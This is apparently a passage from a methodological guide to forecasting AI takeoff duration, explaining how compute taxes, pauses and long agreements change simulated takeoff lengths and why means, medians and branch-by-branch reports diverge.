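(The taxes use the estimate that ten times less compute makes takeoff six times slower. The pauses and the stop allow no research, and the combined row assumes that they don't overlap.)

Most of these additions are small compared with the uncertainty in the baseline. The middle 80% of Davidson's simulated takeoffs last from 0.8 to 12.5 years, a sixteenfold range. A 20% tax multiplies each duration by 1.19, and a 50% tax by only 1.71. Two short pauses would not noticeably change his results.

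Newer evidence hasn't settled the matter. METR estimated in November that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Takeoff duration is inversely proportional to the starting pace, so if that uncertainty persisted until takeoff, it alone would make the longest plausible duration 2.3 times the shortest. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that influential forecasts greatly overstate the length of task that AI can complete in real research. He says the length of task that OpenAI's systems can complete in its own work at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October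 than *AI 2027* projected.

Forecasters also revise their dates by more than most safety measures would move them. Mowshowitz reports that Lifland said in November that his median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. This revision is to an arrival date rather than a duration, but it is larger than every addition in the table except the ten-year agreement.

A small addition can still be worth reporting. Separate curves of takeoff duration with and without a 20% tax overlap almost completely, so the tax seems not to matter. Pairing the runs, as in step 7, shows that the tax makes every takeoff 19% longer. The duration of takeoff is much more uncertain than the tax's effect on it.

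### Inputs that move together

Drawing each input independently creates runs that the forecaster would find implausible. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, 17% of all runs had a feedback loop at least as strong as the one in *AI 2027*. Among runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% did. The same inputs, such as how quickly AI acquires research taste, speed up progress both before and after full automation. Cotra also expects takeoff to be slower if it starts later.

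Kokotajlo has doubted that a later start always means a slower takeoff. A late start could bring a very fast takeoff, because developers would by then have far more compute. A forecaster can include both effects by sampling the start date and the research feedback jointly, then setting the available compute according to that date.

Filtering simulated histories is a simple way to keep such links when new evidence arrives, because each surviving history keeps all its inputs, including any that affect how likely a pause is. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a speedup of that size. They kept only the simulated histories that matched it, which moved the model's median for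 a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May gave later dates, because growth was less steep in those histories.

Assuming that delays are independent of takeoff speed causes the largest errors for pauses. The pause rule from the running example adds nine months to the fastest takeoff in an earlier table and nothing to the slowest. If all three speeds are equally likely, the rule adds 4.3 months on average, so a shortcut that adds 4.3 months to every run understates the delay for the fastest takeoff and overstates it for the slowest.

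| Time for the first doubling | Baseline (months) | With the rule | With the average added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 5.4 | 14.4 | 9.7 |
| One month | 10.8 | 14.8 | 15.1 |
| Two months | 21.6 | 21.6 | 25.9 |

Both methods give a mean of 16.9 months, so checking the mean wouldn't reveal the mistake. But the shortcut gives a one-in-three chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, compared with zero under the rule. Plotting the months added in each run against that run's baseline duration can reveal the mistake. If the points show no trend, the triggers aren't responding to speed.

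Some real triggers depend directly on speed, such as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra interprets METR's report to mean Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In a simulation, fast runs should cross it more often than slow ones. Crossing it need not stop research, since Anthropic has dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

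A forecaster should apply any maximum on takeoff length to the baseline, before adding safety measures. According to AI Futures Project's August update, each of Brendan Halstead's runs draws a maximum of two, five or ten years, or none at all, to allow for AI speeding up chip design and production. Adding a ten-year agreement and then applying a two-year maximum would remove most of the delay from the agreement.

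### Why the mean and the median diverge

Suppose a forecaster is fairly sure that takeoff would last about a year, with an 80% interval from 0.7 to 1.4 years, and then adds a 30% chance of a complete ten-year halt. The mean rises by three years (0.3 × 10), but the median rises by only two months.

This is because the halt affects only 30% of runs and puts them all above the median, where how far above makes no difference. Half of all runs is 71% of the runs without a halt (0.5/0.7), so the new median is the 71st percentile of the old forecast, which in this case is about 14 months. It would still be about 14 months if the halt lasted a century.

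The median can move substantially when the 71st percentile is far from the 50th. Davidson's simulation has a much wider distribution, with a median of 2.9 years and a 71st percentile of roughly 5.5 years. The same 30% chance of a halt would therefore nearly double his median, even though it doesn't specify how long the halt lasts.

The median can jump once the chance of a halt reaches 50%. In the one-year forecast, a 49% chance gives a median of about 1.7 years and a 51% chance gives about 10.6 years, so two forecasters who agree on almost everything could publish medians about nine years apart.

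The medians of successive stages also don't add up to the median of the total. Suppose takeoff consists of three independent stages, each with a median of four months and a long upper tail (a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.8 on the natural-log scale). The medians sum to 12 months, but the median of the total is about 14, because one slow stage can add more time than one fast stage can save. Adding the most likely length of each stage gives only about six months. This difference matters when a forecaster treats a scenario such as *AI 2027*, which uses its writers' most likely year, as a median. Adding a typical safety delay to a typical baseline causes the same problem, which the simulation avoids by adding the two within each run.

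### Published chances of a slowdown

Many takeoff forecasts set slowdowns aside instead of estimating their probability. The AI Futures Project considers a forecast of progress at full technical speed more informative than one that tries to weigh different levels of slowdown. That is reasonable, but anyone who needs an unconditional forecast then has to estimate the probability of slowdowns separately.

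Plan A, which advocates a long agreement, puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Because the estimate comes from the plan's advocates, it is best used as a starting point. Lifland and colleagues urge an industry-wide pause, and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking in a personal capacity, has also called for one, but neither appeal gives a probability that companies will agree.

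OpenAI had two broad stops in its frontier training in the 322 days to 18 November 2026, or about 2.3 a year. If stops occurred at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be roughly 68% in a six-month takeoff and 90% in a one-year takeoff. Two cases at one company can't support such precise figures, and incidents tend to cluster rather than occur at random. The calculation still suggests that a short pause is much more likely than a decade-long agreement.

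Surveys could improve on this by asking how likely a pause would be after a specific trigger. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about several hypothetical evaluation results. For example, they asked how likely progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI had matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. A survey could also ask how likely a company would be to stop its frontier training for at least a month after the same result. Forecasters could use that answer directly in step 5, whereas the answer to a general question about whether a pause is likely combines the chance of the trigger with the chance that a company responds to it.

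A report should give the probability of each branch and the takeoff duration within it. The illustration below assumes a one-year baseline and a 10% probability of a long agreement, and the other figures are judgements.

| Branch | Probability | Takeoff duration | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures beyond the baseline | 30% | 12.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% tax and two short pauses | 60% | 15.1 months | 9.1 months |
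| Ten-year agreement during takeoff | 10% | 132 months | 13.2 months |
| All branches | 100% | Median 15.1 months | Mean 25.9 months |

The mean of nearly 26 months is not typical of any of the three branches, and half of it comes from the least likely one. Raising the chance of an agreement from 5% to 20%, and scaling the other two probabilities proportionally, raises the mean from 20 months to 38, while the median stays at 15.1. Reporting the branches separately lets a reader who disagrees with the 10% chance of an agreement replace it and recalculate, which the mean or median alone would not allow. With a full set of samples, the report should also give an 80% interval for each branch and state how many runs never finished.

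### Pauses that move the dates instead of the duration

Lifland and colleagues want a pause before a superhuman AI researcher exists, so it could easily fall before takeoff begins. If the forecast measures takeoff from the arrival of that researcher, a complete two-year halt beforehand delays the start and end of takeoff by two years each and leaves the duration unchanged. A table of durations alone would show no effect from the halt. A simulation that mistakenly adds the two years to the duration can be identified by its unchanged start date.

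A partial pause can begin before takeoff starts and end during it. Suppose a one-year takeoff is subject to a twelve-month pause with a 25% leak, beginning when one month of research remains before the start milestone. That month of research takes four months, so takeoff starts three months late. The other eight months of the pause fall within takeoff. Only two months of research get done in that time, so takeoff lasts six months longer. Takeoff therefore ends nine months late, but adding all nine months to its duration would overstate the change by half.

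When compute keeps growing, a pause before takeoff can shorten it. In the earlier example of a twelve-month halt, takeoff starts twelve months later and ends 7.1 months later, so its duration falls by 4.9 months to 2.9. Readers given only the duration might conclude that the pause had made matters worse. The end date alone would not show them that governments and safety researchers would have less than three months to respond once takeoff began. The report should therefore give the start date, end date and duration for each branch, with and without the safety measures.
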